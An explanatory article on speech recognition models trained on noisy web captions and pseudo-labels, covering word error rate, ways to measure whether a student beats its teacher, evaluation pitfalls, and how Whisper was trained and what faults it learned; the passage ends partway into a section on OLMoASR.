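# Speech recognition models that outperform the noisy transcripts and pseudo-labels they were trained on

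## What does it mean to train a speech recognizer on imperfect transcripts?

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Modern recognizers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a network by running it on recordings that have transcripts and gradually adjusting these numbers until its output resembles the transcripts. Careful transcripts are expensive, so developers also train on text that is partly wrong, such as captions from the web or the output of another recognizer.

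Many speech recognizers trained on faulty transcripts reproduce the faults, but some end up making fewer errors than the transcripts they learned from. The model being trained is called the student, and a model that writes its training transcripts is called the teacher. In *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) had a small teacher transcribe telephone calls between bank customers and agents, and its transcripts contained about 26 errors per 100 words. A student trained to reproduce these transcripts made 32 errors per 100 words on other calls. A second student, trained using the same transcripts only to score its own attempts, made 14.

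### From sound to text

A computer receives sound as a series of measurements. Whisper, a recognizer that OpenAI trained on transcripts from the web, takes in 16,000 a second. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how software slides a 25-millisecond window along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds and measures the energy in each of 80 frequency bands. Half a minute of speech then becomes 3,000 columns of 80 numbers.

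Whisper is an encoder-decoder, the first recognizer design that *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes. The encoder converts the columns into a shorter sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), each representing a moment of sound and its surroundings. The decoder then produces the text one token (a letter, a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before each new token, it assigns a weight to every encoder vector, takes the weighted average, and combines this with the tokens it has already produced to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A special token marks the end of the text.

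Written out, as in the survey by Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, the probability of a whole transcript C given the audio X is a product with one factor per token:

P(C | X) = P(c₁ | X) × P(c₂ | c₁, X) × P(c₃ | c₁, c₂, X) × …

Without the X, this is the formula of an ordinary language model (LM), a model of which word sequences are likely. The decoder is therefore in effect a language model with audio as an extra input, and Radford and colleagues call Whisper's decoder "an audio-conditional language model". "Ferry" and "fairy" sound almost alike, but a decoder that has just produced "the captain of the" can still assign a higher probability to "ferry". When the audio contains little usable information, however, the decoder can also produce a plausible continuation that doesn't match what was said.

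The main alternative, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), has no such decoder. The network labels every time step with a letter or a blank. A fixed rule merges consecutive repeats of a letter, then deletes the blanks, so "s, blank, e, e, blank, e" becomes "see". The network predicts each label from the audio without using the other labels, so CTC is fast but has no language model of its own.

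Probabilities are not yet a transcript. The simplest way to get one is to take the most probable token at every step; beam search instead keeps several partial transcripts alive and picks the best at the end. At this stage developers can bring in an external language model, trained on text alone. The most popular method, shallow fusion, ranks each candidate by

log P(C | X) + γ log P(C),

where the second probability comes from the external model and γ sets its influence. Suppose the recognizer gives the "fairy" version of a sentence a probability of 0.5 and the "ferry" version 0.4, while the language model considers "ferry" ten times as likely. With γ at 0.3, the recognizer's preference for "fairy" is worth 0.22 (the natural logarithm of 0.5/0.4) and the language model's preference for "ferry" 0.69, so "ferry" wins. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that text is far easier to collect than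 text paired with speech. For students of faulty transcripts there is a further attraction: books and news articles contain no mishearings, so a language model can supply corrections that the transcripts lack.

### Counting errors

The standard measure of a recognizer is its word error rate (WER). Software aligns the output with a reference transcript, using as few changes as possible, and counts the substituted words (S), the inserted words (I) and the deleted words (D). With N words in the reference,

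WER = (S + I + D) / N.

If the reference is "the ferry leaves the island at nine" and the output is "the fairy leaves island at nine today", the output has one substitution ("fairy" for "ferry"), one deletion (the second "the") and one insertion ("today"). Three errors over seven reference words give a word error rate (WER) of about 43%. The rate can exceed 100% because nothing limits the number of insertions. The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters, which suits languages such as Mandarin.

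The word error rate depends heavily on who is speaking, to whom, and into what microphone. Jurafsky and Martin list rough figures for strong systems of 2023 and 2024: 1.4% on clean English audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers, 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones, and 51.2% on a collection of Swahili recordings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a running comparison of 86 recognizers. In March 2026, the best average over its short English recordings was 5.42%, by an encoder-decoder from the company Cohere. The best CTC model ranked 34th with 7.40%, but it processed audio about five times as fast.

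WER has two weaknesses that matter when the gap between a student and its teacher is small. It penalizes harmless differences of style, so evaluators first standardize both texts by removing punctuation and filler words and unifying spellings. Radford and colleagues found that this step cut the measured rate by up to half on some test sets, usually because of a quirk such as a space inside contractions. WER also counts every word equally. In *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, Zhong and Bezzam (2026) tested a version of Whisper and NVIDIA's Parakeet on workplace recordings full of file paths, phone numbers and similar values. Both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper got 87% of these critical values right and Parakeet 79%.

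### Where the training text comes from

A gold transcript is written by a careful human transcriber, and researchers treat it as correct. LibriSpeech, the best-known English collection, has gold transcripts for about 1,000 hours of audiobooks, and Switchboard has them for 240 hours of telephone conversations. One project pooled seven such collections, which totaled 5,140 hours. For many uses, no gold transcripts exist. Kumar and colleagues give the example of calls in banking, healthcare and insurance, where transcribers must know the specialist vocabulary and work under strict confidentiality.

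Even error rates measured against gold transcripts are a limited guide to how well a recognizer transcribes speech. Radford and colleagues report that Deep Speech 2 measured a human error rate of 5.8% on clean LibriSpeech recordings in 2015, and that by 2021 the best recognizer had reached 1.4%. They doubt that the recognizer was better than people at transcription. It had trained on LibriSpeech and so had adapted to that collection, whereas the human transcribers had little or no practice on it. On other recordings, models trained on LibriSpeech did far worse than people.

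Weak transcripts are unchecked texts found with audio, usually web captions. There are more of them than any transcription budget could pay for, and Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio paired with them. Their quality varies, and some are output from older recognizers that isn't labeled as such.

A model can transcribe audio that has no transcript. A model-generated transcript used as a training target is called a pseudo-label, and the supply is limited only by the available audio and computing time. The model that generates the pseudo-labels (the teacher) need not be separate from the model being trained (the student). *A Practical Recipe for Semi-Supervised Federated ASR* (2026) treats the source of pseudo-labels as a central design choice and lists several options: a fixed model, a running average of the student's successive versions, or the student in its current state. Training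 a model on labels generated by itself or an earlier version of itself is called self-training.

### What training rewards

Whatever the origin of the transcript, the usual training procedure handles it in the same way. It minimizes the cross-entropy between the student's predictions and the transcript. For a recording X with the target tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, this loss is

L = − Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, X),

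that is, the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to each target token, summed over the transcript. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Now let the speaker say "ferry" and the pseudo-label read "fairy". If the student rightly considers "fairy" improbable, this one word contributes more than forty times as much to the loss as a word on which student and transcript agree, and training pushes hard to make "fairy" more likely. Nothing in the formula separates a correct target from a wrong one.

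The error also affects training on the words after it. During training, the decoder receives the transcript's earlier words rather than its own output, so the student is trained to continue from "fairy" as though the speaker had said it. For these reasons, Kumar and colleagues consider the whole recipe "structurally flawed", though they grant that it is simple and effective.

Two facts that the formula doesn't show help explain why training on imperfect transcripts works at all. First, training adds up the loss over thousands of hours of speech, and one set of adjustable numbers has to serve all of them, so the student cannot fit each faulty transcript separately unless it has the capacity and training time to memorize it. Second, the student has usually had some training before it sees the transcripts. In wav2vec 2.0, a widely used method of pretraining on audio without transcripts, the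 network receives recordings with stretches masked out and has to pick the right content for each gap from a set that includes decoys. Developers then fine-tune the network, or continue its training, on a small number of transcripts. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, report strong results on LibriSpeech from 53,000 hours of unlabeled audio and as little as ten minutes of transcribed speech.

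Ten minutes of speech can contain only a small fraction of a language's sounds and words, so most of what such a recognizer can do must come from pretraining. The transcripts mainly connect what it has already learned to spelling. Kumar and colleagues' student models for banking had even more prior training, which included a pretrained audio encoder, a pretrained language model, and 960 hours of LibriSpeech with gold transcripts. Their error rate on bank calls before adaptation was still 66%, so prior training was far from solving the task.

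### The question of weak-to-strong generalization

AI safety researchers face the same puzzle with AI assistants. Developers have people rate a model's answers, then train the model towards the answers with high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ask whether people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, whose answers they can no longer judge reliably. For instance, a model might write a million lines of complicated code, and a person would have to judge whether the code is safe to run.

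Nobody could test that directly in 2023, so OpenAI researchers studied a stand-in question, which the public announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), phrases as "can small models supervise large models?" The researchers first train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. They then use it to label new examples, with some mistakes, and train a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels. They also train a copy of the large model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student does better than its supervisor. The performance gap recovered is the share of the gap between the supervisor and the copy trained on correct labels that the student closes.

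Burns and colleagues describe two possible outcomes of training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels. The strong model might learn to imitate the supervisor, including its errors, because the training rewards imitation. But a model that can write complicated code presumably already represents whether code does what the user wanted. Training then only has to draw out this existing ability, and flawed labels may be enough for that. Unlike random misprints, however, the supervisor's mistakes cluster on the examples that are hard for a weak model, so the strong model can learn them as a pattern.

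In the language model experiments, the students consistently beat their supervisors but usually didn't reach the level of the comparison model. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and the training objective, and warns that a student trained too long on weak labels will overfit to them.

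Speech recognition is a good setting for studying whether a student model can outdo its teacher because the correct transcript is usually available. A researcher can replay the recording and write down what the speaker said, or use one of the large test collections that already have gold transcripts. Researchers can also take a single wrong word in the teacher's transcript and check whether the student repeats it. The problem also arises in practice, since a company with thousands of hours of calls and no transcripts has to use an imperfect supervisor.

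Speech recognition differs in some ways from weak-to-strong generalization. Many speech students are smaller than their teachers, so they are not examples of it even when they outperform those teachers. A more serious difference is that people can transcribe speech, so the task is not beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues raise a related worry about their own experiments, that their strong models' pretraining data already contained human-level work on the tasks, which may have made those skills unusually easy to draw out. A recognizer whose language model was trained on correct human prose has the same advantage, but a future system working beyond human ability might not.

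## How can we tell that a student has exceeded its transcripts?

The claim that a student outperforms its training data can mean three things. The student may make fewer errors than its training transcripts contain, fewer than its teacher makes on the same test recordings, or fewer than a gold-trained student, which is an identical model trained on careful human transcripts of the same training audio. Each of these can be true when another is false, though people often confuse them.

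The table gives invented error rates for three projects, in errors per 100 words on the same test recordings. The labeling procedure is everything used to produce the pseudo-labels, which may include a language model as well as the teacher.

| Project | Labeling procedure | Teacher alone | Student | Gold-trained student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

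In project A, the labels are the teacher's uncorrected output. The student beats both the teacher and the labels, though it would have learned more from human transcripts. In project B, a language model corrected the teacher's output, so the student beats the teacher but not the corrected labels. In project C, a small student is worse than its large teacher, yet it learned more from the teacher's transcripts than it would have from human ones. Web captions usually have no known teacher, so the student can only be compared with the captions and with a student trained on human transcripts.

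### Two measures of recovery

Speech researchers usually report how far pseudo-labels moved a student from a baseline towards a gold-trained student:

WER recovery = (WER of baseline − WER of student) / (WER of baseline − WER of gold-trained student)

*Semi-supervised ASR by End-to-end Self-training* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2020) started with a baseline trained on 7,040 transcribed recordings of sentences read aloud from the Wall Street Journal. The network then generated labels for about 37,000 more recordings and trained on them as it went. Word error rate (WER) on the test set fell from 11.43% to 9.78%, compared with 7.87% for a system trained on human transcripts of the larger set. The recovery, or the share of the gap between the baseline and that system that self-training closed, is (11.43 − 9.78) / (11.43 − 7.87), or 46%.

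The 7.87% comes from another group's system, EESEN, not from an identical student. Chen and colleagues had already cut their own baseline's WER from 13.22% to 11.43% by adding distorted copies of the training audio, so their network might have done better than EESEN if trained on the same human transcripts. If its WER had been 7.0%, the recovery would be 37%.

The performance gap recovered (PGR), from research on weak-to-strong generalization, starts from the supervisor instead of a baseline. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out for scores where higher is better. For error rates, it becomes:

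PGR = (WER of teacher − WER of student) / (WER of teacher − WER of gold-trained student)

A PGR of 0 means that the student only matched its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it matched the gold-trained student. When the baseline is also the teacher, the two formulas are the same. Chen and colleagues' baseline produced the first labels for its own further training, so their PGR, measured from that initial teacher, is also 46%.

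The measures part when a language model improves the labels. Kahn, Lee and Hannun (2019), in *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, trained a baseline on 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks with gold transcripts. They combined it with a language model to label another 360 hours, and trained a new student on all 460. They then tested every model with and without the language model, with these results on clean recordings:

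| Model | WER without language model | WER with language model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.85% | 8.06% |
| Student | 10.27% | 6.46% |
| Gold-trained student | 7.99% | 4.23% |

Without the language model, the student's WER recovery is 67%. But its labels came from the baseline with the language model, which has a WER of 8.06%, and the student on its own is worse, at 10.27%. The PGR is therefore (8.06 − 10.27) / (8.06 − 7.99), or about −32. The minus sign shows that the student is worse than its teacher, but the size means little because even the gold-trained student barely beat the teacher, which makes the denominator close to zero. When every system uses the language model, the baseline is the teacher again and both measures give 42%.

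Recovery can also exceed 100% even when the student has not outperformed human transcripts. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Speech Recognition via Local Prior Matching*, report 108% on LibriSpeech's noisier test recordings, where their student had a WER of 16.27% and the gold-trained model 17.36%. However, the student learned from 860 hours of untranscribed audio, including 500 hours from the noisier part of the collection, while the gold-trained model was trained on 460 hours, all clean. Kahn and colleagues trained a very similar network on gold transcripts for 600 hours, including the noisier 500, and it reached 11.28% on the same test. Compared with that model, Hsu and colleagues' student has a recovery of 74%.

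### Unequal comparisons

Comparing the labels' error rate with the student's can mislead, because researchers usually measure label errors on training audio and student errors on test audio, and one may be much harder than the other. In one of Kahn and colleagues' experiments, the labels the baseline produced without a language model had a WER of 14.45% on the training audio. The student trained on them had a WER of 12.27% on clean development recordings and 33.42% on noisier ones, which looks slightly better than the labels on clean speech and far worse on noisy speech. But the baseline itself had 14.00% and 37.02% on those two sets, so the student had improved on both, and by more points on the noisy one.

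The same caution applies to Kumar and colleagues' results on bank calls. The error rates for the teacher's transcripts and for the students come from different calls, so we would need the teacher's error rate on the students' test calls to know how much the better student improved on the teacher.

A researcher can also score the student on its training audio, if gold transcripts exist that the student never saw. This test is strict because the student could have memorized the errors in its training labels. Hsu and colleagues scored their model's own transcripts of the untranscribed audio it trained on. Between the start and end of training, WER fell from 14.81% to 7.37% on the clean part of that audio and from 29.03% to 13.00% on the noisy part. Kahn and colleagues' baseline had labeled the same audio with a language model's help, and its labels had a WER of 8.25% on the clean part and 21.51%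 on the noisy part.

Human transcripts often contribute more to a student's gain than the term "pseudo-label" suggests. Chen and colleagues' student saw 8 human-transcribed recordings for every 32 with pseudo-labels. To separate the effect of the pseudo-labels from that of longer training, one can train the baseline for the same number of additional steps on the human transcripts alone. Human transcripts can also guide training without serving as targets. Hsu and colleagues updated their label-writing model with the student's latest weights only when the student made fewer character errors on a human-transcribed validation set. Updating on a fixed schedule instead raised the student's WER on clean development recordings from 9.00% to 9.52%. Distil-Whisper, a smaller model trained on Whisper's output, learned only from pseudo-labels that were close enough to existing human transcripts. The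 labels that pass such a filter can be much better than the teacher's typical output, so a student that beats the teacher may still be worse than the labels it learned from.

The student should also be compared with the teacher at its best. In Kahn and colleagues' results, adding a language model nearly halves the baseline's WER without any new training. A student that beats only the bare baseline may have done little more than absorb some of the information already in the language model. The way software divides a recording also affects WER. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's commercial recognizer had a WER of 6.42% on whole conversations and 5.09% on the same conversations cut in advance at the boundaries of the reference transcript. Comparisons between Distil-Whisper and Whisper on long recordings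 also depend on how the audio is divided.

### Differences of style

The measured gap between a student and its teacher depends on how evaluators standardize the text, even when both transcribe the same audio, and a difference in style can reverse a ranking. In *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) ran the same version of Whisper in two ways on Polish speeches from VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament recordings. By default, it wrote most numbers in digits, and with a suitable prompt, it spelled them out. Against references with spelled-out numbers, the prompted run had a lower error rate (7.52% against 7.85%). After the researchers converted the numbers in all the texts to digits, it had a higher error rate (7.23% against 6.97%). A student that had only learned the references' way of writing numbers could show the same false gain over its teacher.

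The normalizer may favor one model over another. OpenAI developed Whisper's normalizer together with the model, so Radford and colleagues compared it with an independent one. It didn't favor Whisper on most test sets, but on three collections rich in contractions or numbers it lowered Whisper's WER by more than other models'. *What is lost in Normalization?* (2024) points out that Whisper's rules also delete vowel signs in Hindi, Bengali and Tamil along with the punctuation, so some wrong vowels no longer count as errors.

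No normalizer can remove every difference in wording. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (Akeret, 2026) trained Whisper to turn Swiss German speech into Standard German text, with broadcast subtitles as the main source of weak transcripts. WER on a separate test set fell from 28.56% to 25.60%. A rule-based classifier labeled only 13.8 points of that 25.60% as real mistakes and most of the rest as valid rewordings, such as a different past tense. In a hand check of 60 outputs, many of the labeled mistakes were acceptable wordings, so the true figure is probably lower. Akeret then trained the original Whisper on the test set itself, with no other Swiss German data, and got 13.88% on a sample of 200 recordings. He attributes this mainly to the model learning the test's conventions, though memorized sentences could also explain some of the improvement.

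Transcription style can also make a student look worse than it is. Gold training transcripts often come from the same project as the test references and follow the same conventions, while pseudo-labels follow the teacher's. The gold-trained student then gains an advantage from matching the references' style, not from recognizing speech better, and WER recovery comes out too low. Sometimes there is no single correct style. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 recognizers on stuttered speech, first against transcripts that kept every repetition and then against transcripts of the intended sentence. The recognizers ranked differently under the two sets of references.

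### Errors in the reference

Gold transcripts contain mistakes too. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites professional transcribers' error rates of 5.1–5.9% on Switchboard telephone conversations and 6.8–11.3% on CallHome. When a student and its teacher are one or two percentage points apart, errors this large can determine which appears better.

Faria and colleagues hired a linguist to correct the Switchboard references, and also changed some of the scoring rules. The WER of a research system from IBM fell from 4.63% to 2.30%. Amazon's recognizer had a lower WER than Microsoft's before the changes (8.25% against 8.62%) but a higher one afterward (5.01% against 4.50%). The lead changed three times along the way, and Amazon lost it once because the scoring stopped penalizing recognizers for leaving out "uh-huh".

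Correcting the references also helps some models much more than others. *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), an update to the testing firm Artificial Analysis' speech benchmark, reports that hand-correcting the VoxPopuli references lowered WER by an average of 3.5 percentage points. WER fell by 5.1 points for Whisper's large version but rose by 1.4 points for Google's Chirp 2. The gap between the two models therefore changed by 6.5 points, about four times the whole improvement in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

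Some models appear to have learned the errors in a benchmark's reference transcripts. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, used four recognizers to find places where the English VoxPopuli references contradict the audio. They flagged about 3% of the words, spread over 40% of the clips. For instance, the references regularly omit the "thank you" that speakers say to the president. The six models with the best WER, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18–30% of these errors, while no model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced over 10%. When the researchers added a few seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of the clips, several of the six mostly transcribed what the speaker had said, so they could evidently recognize the words. It is unknown how the models came to reproduce the errors. On such a test, a student trained on accurate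 pseudo-labels could score worse than one trained on the gold transcripts because its output is more faithful to the speech.

A machine-made reference is biased toward the recognizer that produced it. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study of software that cleans up noisy speech, replaced human references with a recognizer's transcripts of the clean audio, and the same recognizer's measured accuracy on the processed audio rose by about 2 percentage points. A reference based on a teacher's output, even one that humans have edited, favors the teacher and any student that copies its mistakes.

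### The minimum comparison

To show that a student exceeded its source, a researcher has to compare it on the same held-out recordings with the complete procedure that produced its labels, including any language model and any combination of teachers. If the student uses a language model at test time, the teacher must use it too. For a student trained on web captions, the captions of the test recordings replace the teacher's output in the comparison.

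People should write the reference transcripts without starting from either system's output, and both outputs should go through the same normalizer. The researcher can then listen to the places where the two outputs differ. Where they agree, a reference error adds equally to both systems' error counts, so the researcher can check the errors that could change the result without auditing the whole test set.

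The difference also has to be larger than chance would produce. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation software, checks this with a paired bootstrap, which draws clips at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It computes the difference between the two systems on that set and repeats the process thousands of times. If the middle 95% of the differences all favor the student, chance in the selection of clips is an unlikely explanation. This method doesn't account for chance in the selection of speakers, so a test with few voices needs a version that draws speakers at random and includes all of each speaker's clips. It also doesn't account for luck in training, and checking for that requires training several students from different random starting points.

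To support the further claim that pseudo-labels are at least as good as human transcripts, researchers must compare the student with one trained on human transcripts of the same audio, with the same architecture, initial weights and training time.

Kahn and colleagues come close to the minimum evidence needed to show that a student has exceeded its transcripts. On the same recordings and with the same language model, their teacher's word error rate was 8.06% and their student's was 6.46%. But the student had also trained on the teacher's 100 hours of human transcripts, so the result only supports a claim about training on pseudo-labels and human transcripts together.

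## What did Whisper learn from unreliable web transcripts?

Whisper's training text came from the web, and nobody had checked most of it. Researchers had been training recognizers on such text for about 25 years, starting with closed captions from American television. They usually checked the captions with a recognizer, as the most recent work still does.

### Training on television captions

For *Improving Acoustic Models by Watching Television*, Witbrock and Hauptmann (1997) of Carnegie Mellon University recorded news broadcasts together with their captions. The captions had a word error rate (WER) of 15.7% against professional transcripts, while the Sphinx-II recognizer had a WER of 62.2% on a half-hour news show. But captioners and recognizers make largely independent mistakes, so a stretch of at least three words on which the two texts agree is very likely correct. Keeping only such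 stretches left 4.5% of the spoken words, or less than three minutes per hour of television. After training on about 18,000 of these words, the recognizer had a WER of 59.5%. Witbrock and Hauptmann noted that the gains might soon run out, because the method selects speech that the recognizer already gets right.

In *Portability Issues for Speech Recognition Technologies* (2001), Lamel, Lefevre and colleagues gave the captions a smaller role. They trained a first model on one hour of gold transcripts, then used it with a language model built partly from the captions to transcribe about 500 hours of news. A new model trained on all of this output had a WER of 20.2%. Training only on the passages that agreed with the captions used a fifth less audio and lowered the WER to 19.4%. A model trained on 123 hours of gold transcripts had a WER of 18.0%.

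Their experiments also include an early case of a student outperforming its teacher. In one version, the language model was built only from news text older than the broadcasts, so the captions could not help with the wording. The one-hour model had a WER of 36.1%, and a model trained on its transcripts of 58 hours of broadcasts had a WER of 27.9% on the same test with the same language model.

Captions were attractive because they were plentiful. According to *English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2019), American news collections had 144 hours with careful transcripts and about 8,000 hours with captions alone. YouTube had far more captioned audio. At Google, Soltau, Liao and Sak (2016), in *Neural Speech Recognizer*, began with about 500,000 hours of video with English captions uploaded by users. They ran a recognizer adjusted to favor phrases from each caption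 and kept the segments where its output matched the caption, which amounted to a quarter of the audio. On a test set of YouTube videos, one type of network had a WER of 20.3% after training on 5,000 hours of this material, 17.7% after 50,000 and 16.7% after 125,000.

### How OpenAI built the training set

Radford and colleagues collected audio with transcripts from the web and trained Whisper to reproduce the transcripts almost as they found them, including punctuation and capital letters. Of the 680,000 hours they kept, 117,000 were in languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired non-English speech with English text so that Whisper would also learn to translate. The remaining 438,000 or so were English speech with English transcripts.

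The raw collection contained many poor transcripts, some of them produced by older recognizers. Research on translation had found that mixing human and machine text harmed the resulting systems, so Radford and colleagues wrote rules to detect machine-made captions from their style. Older recognizers often produce text entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case, or never use a comma, and people rarely write that way. The rules removed any transcript with one of these features. They don't check whether the words are right, so a careless human transcript with good punctuation passes.

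The team then checked whether each transcript was in the same language as its audio, using one program to identify the language of the speech and another to identify the language of the text. It excluded mismatched pairs from the transcription data but used those with English text as translation data. The team also removed near-duplicate transcripts.

Software then cut the audio into 30-second segments and paired each segment with the text timestamped within it. The training set kept some of the segments without speech to teach Whisper to recognize silence. Cutting by timestamps can introduce new errors. If captions appear two seconds late, a segment's text may include words spoken just before the segment began and lack words spoken at its end.

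The last filter worked on whole sources. OpenAI's researchers trained a first model, calculated its error rate on each source of training data, and inspected the sources by hand, starting with those that were large and had high error rates. They found partly transcribed recordings, transcripts that were misaligned with the audio, and machine-made captions that the rules had missed. Soltau and colleagues had used a recognizer to accept or reject each segment, but OpenAI used the first model's errors only to decide which sources to inspect, so many bad transcripts in otherwise decent sources must have survived.

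Training then made between two and three passes through the data. A later version, large-v2, had 2.5 times as much training, with added measures against overfitting. Most of the published results are for this version.

### How well Whisper transcribes

Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on speech collections without using any of their training data. For comparison, they chose a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on LibriSpeech's gold transcripts that had the same WER as Whisper, 2.7%, on clean LibriSpeech recordings. On 13 other English test sets, Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average. The reduction was 16% on LibriSpeech's noisier recordings and 75% on Artie, a collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud. On dinner-party conversations, Whisper's WER was 25.5%, compared with 65.8% for the LibriSpeech model.

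But the two models differ in more than their transcripts. Whisper was trained on several hundred times as much transcribed speech, from many kinds of recordings. The appendix to the same paper includes a fairer comparison, with a CTC model from NVIDIA trained on a mixture of existing speech collections. Its WER averaged 11.3% over all 14 English test sets, slightly better than large-v2's 12.1%. It did much better on Switchboard telephone calls (8.2% against 13.8%) but worse on the dinner parties (30.5% against 25.5%). The mixture included LibriSpeech and perhaps training data from other test collections, which would give NVIDIA's model an advantage. Still, much of Whisper's lead over the LibriSpeech model probably comes from the variety of its training audio.

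The researchers also compared Whisper with five professional transcription services on 25 recordings, including broadcasts, phone calls and meetings. Four services used only human transcribers, and their WER was a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. The fifth gave its transcribers computer assistance, and its WER was 1.15 percentage points lower than Whisper's. With only 25 recordings, the ranking is uncertain, but a large gap between Whisper and the professionals is unlikely for English of this kind. The results of all the tests are also in some doubt because the researchers searched the training data for overlap with only one test collection, the TED talks of TED-LIUM 3, which they considered the most at risk.

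### Does accuracy stop at the quality of the transcripts?

Radford and colleagues worried that a model trained on noisy transcripts might improve quickly at first and then stop once it was as accurate as its training text, which might be much worse than a careful person's work. They also worried that larger models, with more capacity to learn the peculiarities of the data, might do worse on other recordings.

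They tested this by training models with 39 million to 1,550 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The average WER over the 14 English test sets was 20.1% for the smallest English-only model, 13.7% at 244 million parameters and 12.4% at 769 million. The largest model, which was multilingual, had 12.2%. In other languages and in translation, the gains continued up to the largest size. The second worry therefore looks unfounded, at least for average accuracy and models up to this size.

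They also trained the 769-million-parameter model on random portions of the data. The hours in this table include all languages and the translation data, and the English column is an average over 12 test sets.

| Hours of training data | WER, English | WER, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
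| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The first fourfold increase in training data halved the English error rate, while the final 12.5-fold increase lowered it by one percentage point. Radford and colleagues suggest that English accuracy was nearing the human level, and the comparison with professional transcribers supports this. They also say the models may have been too small or trained too little to benefit from the full data set.

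However, the same flattening would appear if faulty training transcripts limited the model, or if the tests' reference transcripts contained errors. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how accurate the training transcripts were. The continuing gains in other languages don't settle the question either, because most of those languages had less than 1,000 hours of audio and may still have been far from any limit.

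Radford and colleagues never reported the WER of the web transcripts, so the claim that Whisper is more accurate than they are is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because Whisper comes close to professional transcribers and the team found many sources with missing or misplaced text. Studies of television captions also support it. Witbrock and Hauptmann measured a WER of 15.7% for such captions, and Lamel and colleagues cite a disagreement of about 12% between captions and manual transcripts in a later collection. But these figures are for American news in the 1990s, and nobody knows whether the captions in Whisper's filtered data have similar error rates. If careful people wrote most of them, Whisper might only have matched its training text, or been slightly less accurate.

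The researchers could easily have run a small direct test. One of the paper's test sets consists of 64 segments from *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert*, and they made its reference transcripts by correcting the show's closed captions by hand. Scoring the uncorrected captions against the corrected ones would have given a caption error rate to compare with Whisper's 5.1% on the same segments, but the paper doesn't report that rate. Late-night television has better captions than much of the web, so this would be a hard test for Whisper.

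### What Whisper learned wrongly

Whisper clearly learned some faults from its training data. Early versions tended to insert plausible but almost always incorrect speaker names. Many web transcripts put the speaker's name before each turn, but a 30-second audio segment seldom reveals who is talking. Training therefore taught Whisper to write a name before a turn even when the audio didn't indicate which one. Radford and colleagues fixed this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without speaker names.

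The training transcripts often included the correct name when the audio did not, so a model trained to reproduce them had to guess. The errors therefore didn't come from copying wrong words. The same could happen with any text that goes beyond the speech, such as a description of what is on the screen.

Another fault came from OpenAI's own processing. The training set appeared to contain 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than for French, Spanish or Russian. Yet Whisper translated Welsh badly, scoring 13 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the "Welsh" turned out to be English speech with English captions. The captions may have been good, but the program that identified spoken languages had mistaken the speech for Welsh, so a rule for speech and captions in different languages filed the recordings under translation.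 The program's labels also served as training targets, so Whisper was learning to label some English speech as Welsh.

This error is easy to miss in an average score. Whisper's overall translation score was the best published at the time, and the problem became apparent only because Whisper did much worse on Welsh than expected from the amount of training data.

Whisper also sometimes leaves out the first or last words of a segment, repeats itself in a loop, or produces text unrelated to the audio. Radford and colleagues attribute these errors to several causes, including how encoder-decoder models generate text and how the text is aligned with the audio. They observed that larger models confused similar-sounding words less often, but that these other errors were more persistent.

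### OLMoASR and the value of filtering

OpenAI released Whisper's models but not its training data, so outsiders couldn't examine the effect of each filter. In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) recreated the experiment and published their models, their code and the identifiers of the audio and transcripts. They gathered 3 million hours of English audio with 17 million transcripts from the public internet, reduced this to 1 million hours, and trained models with Whisper's architecture and model sizes.

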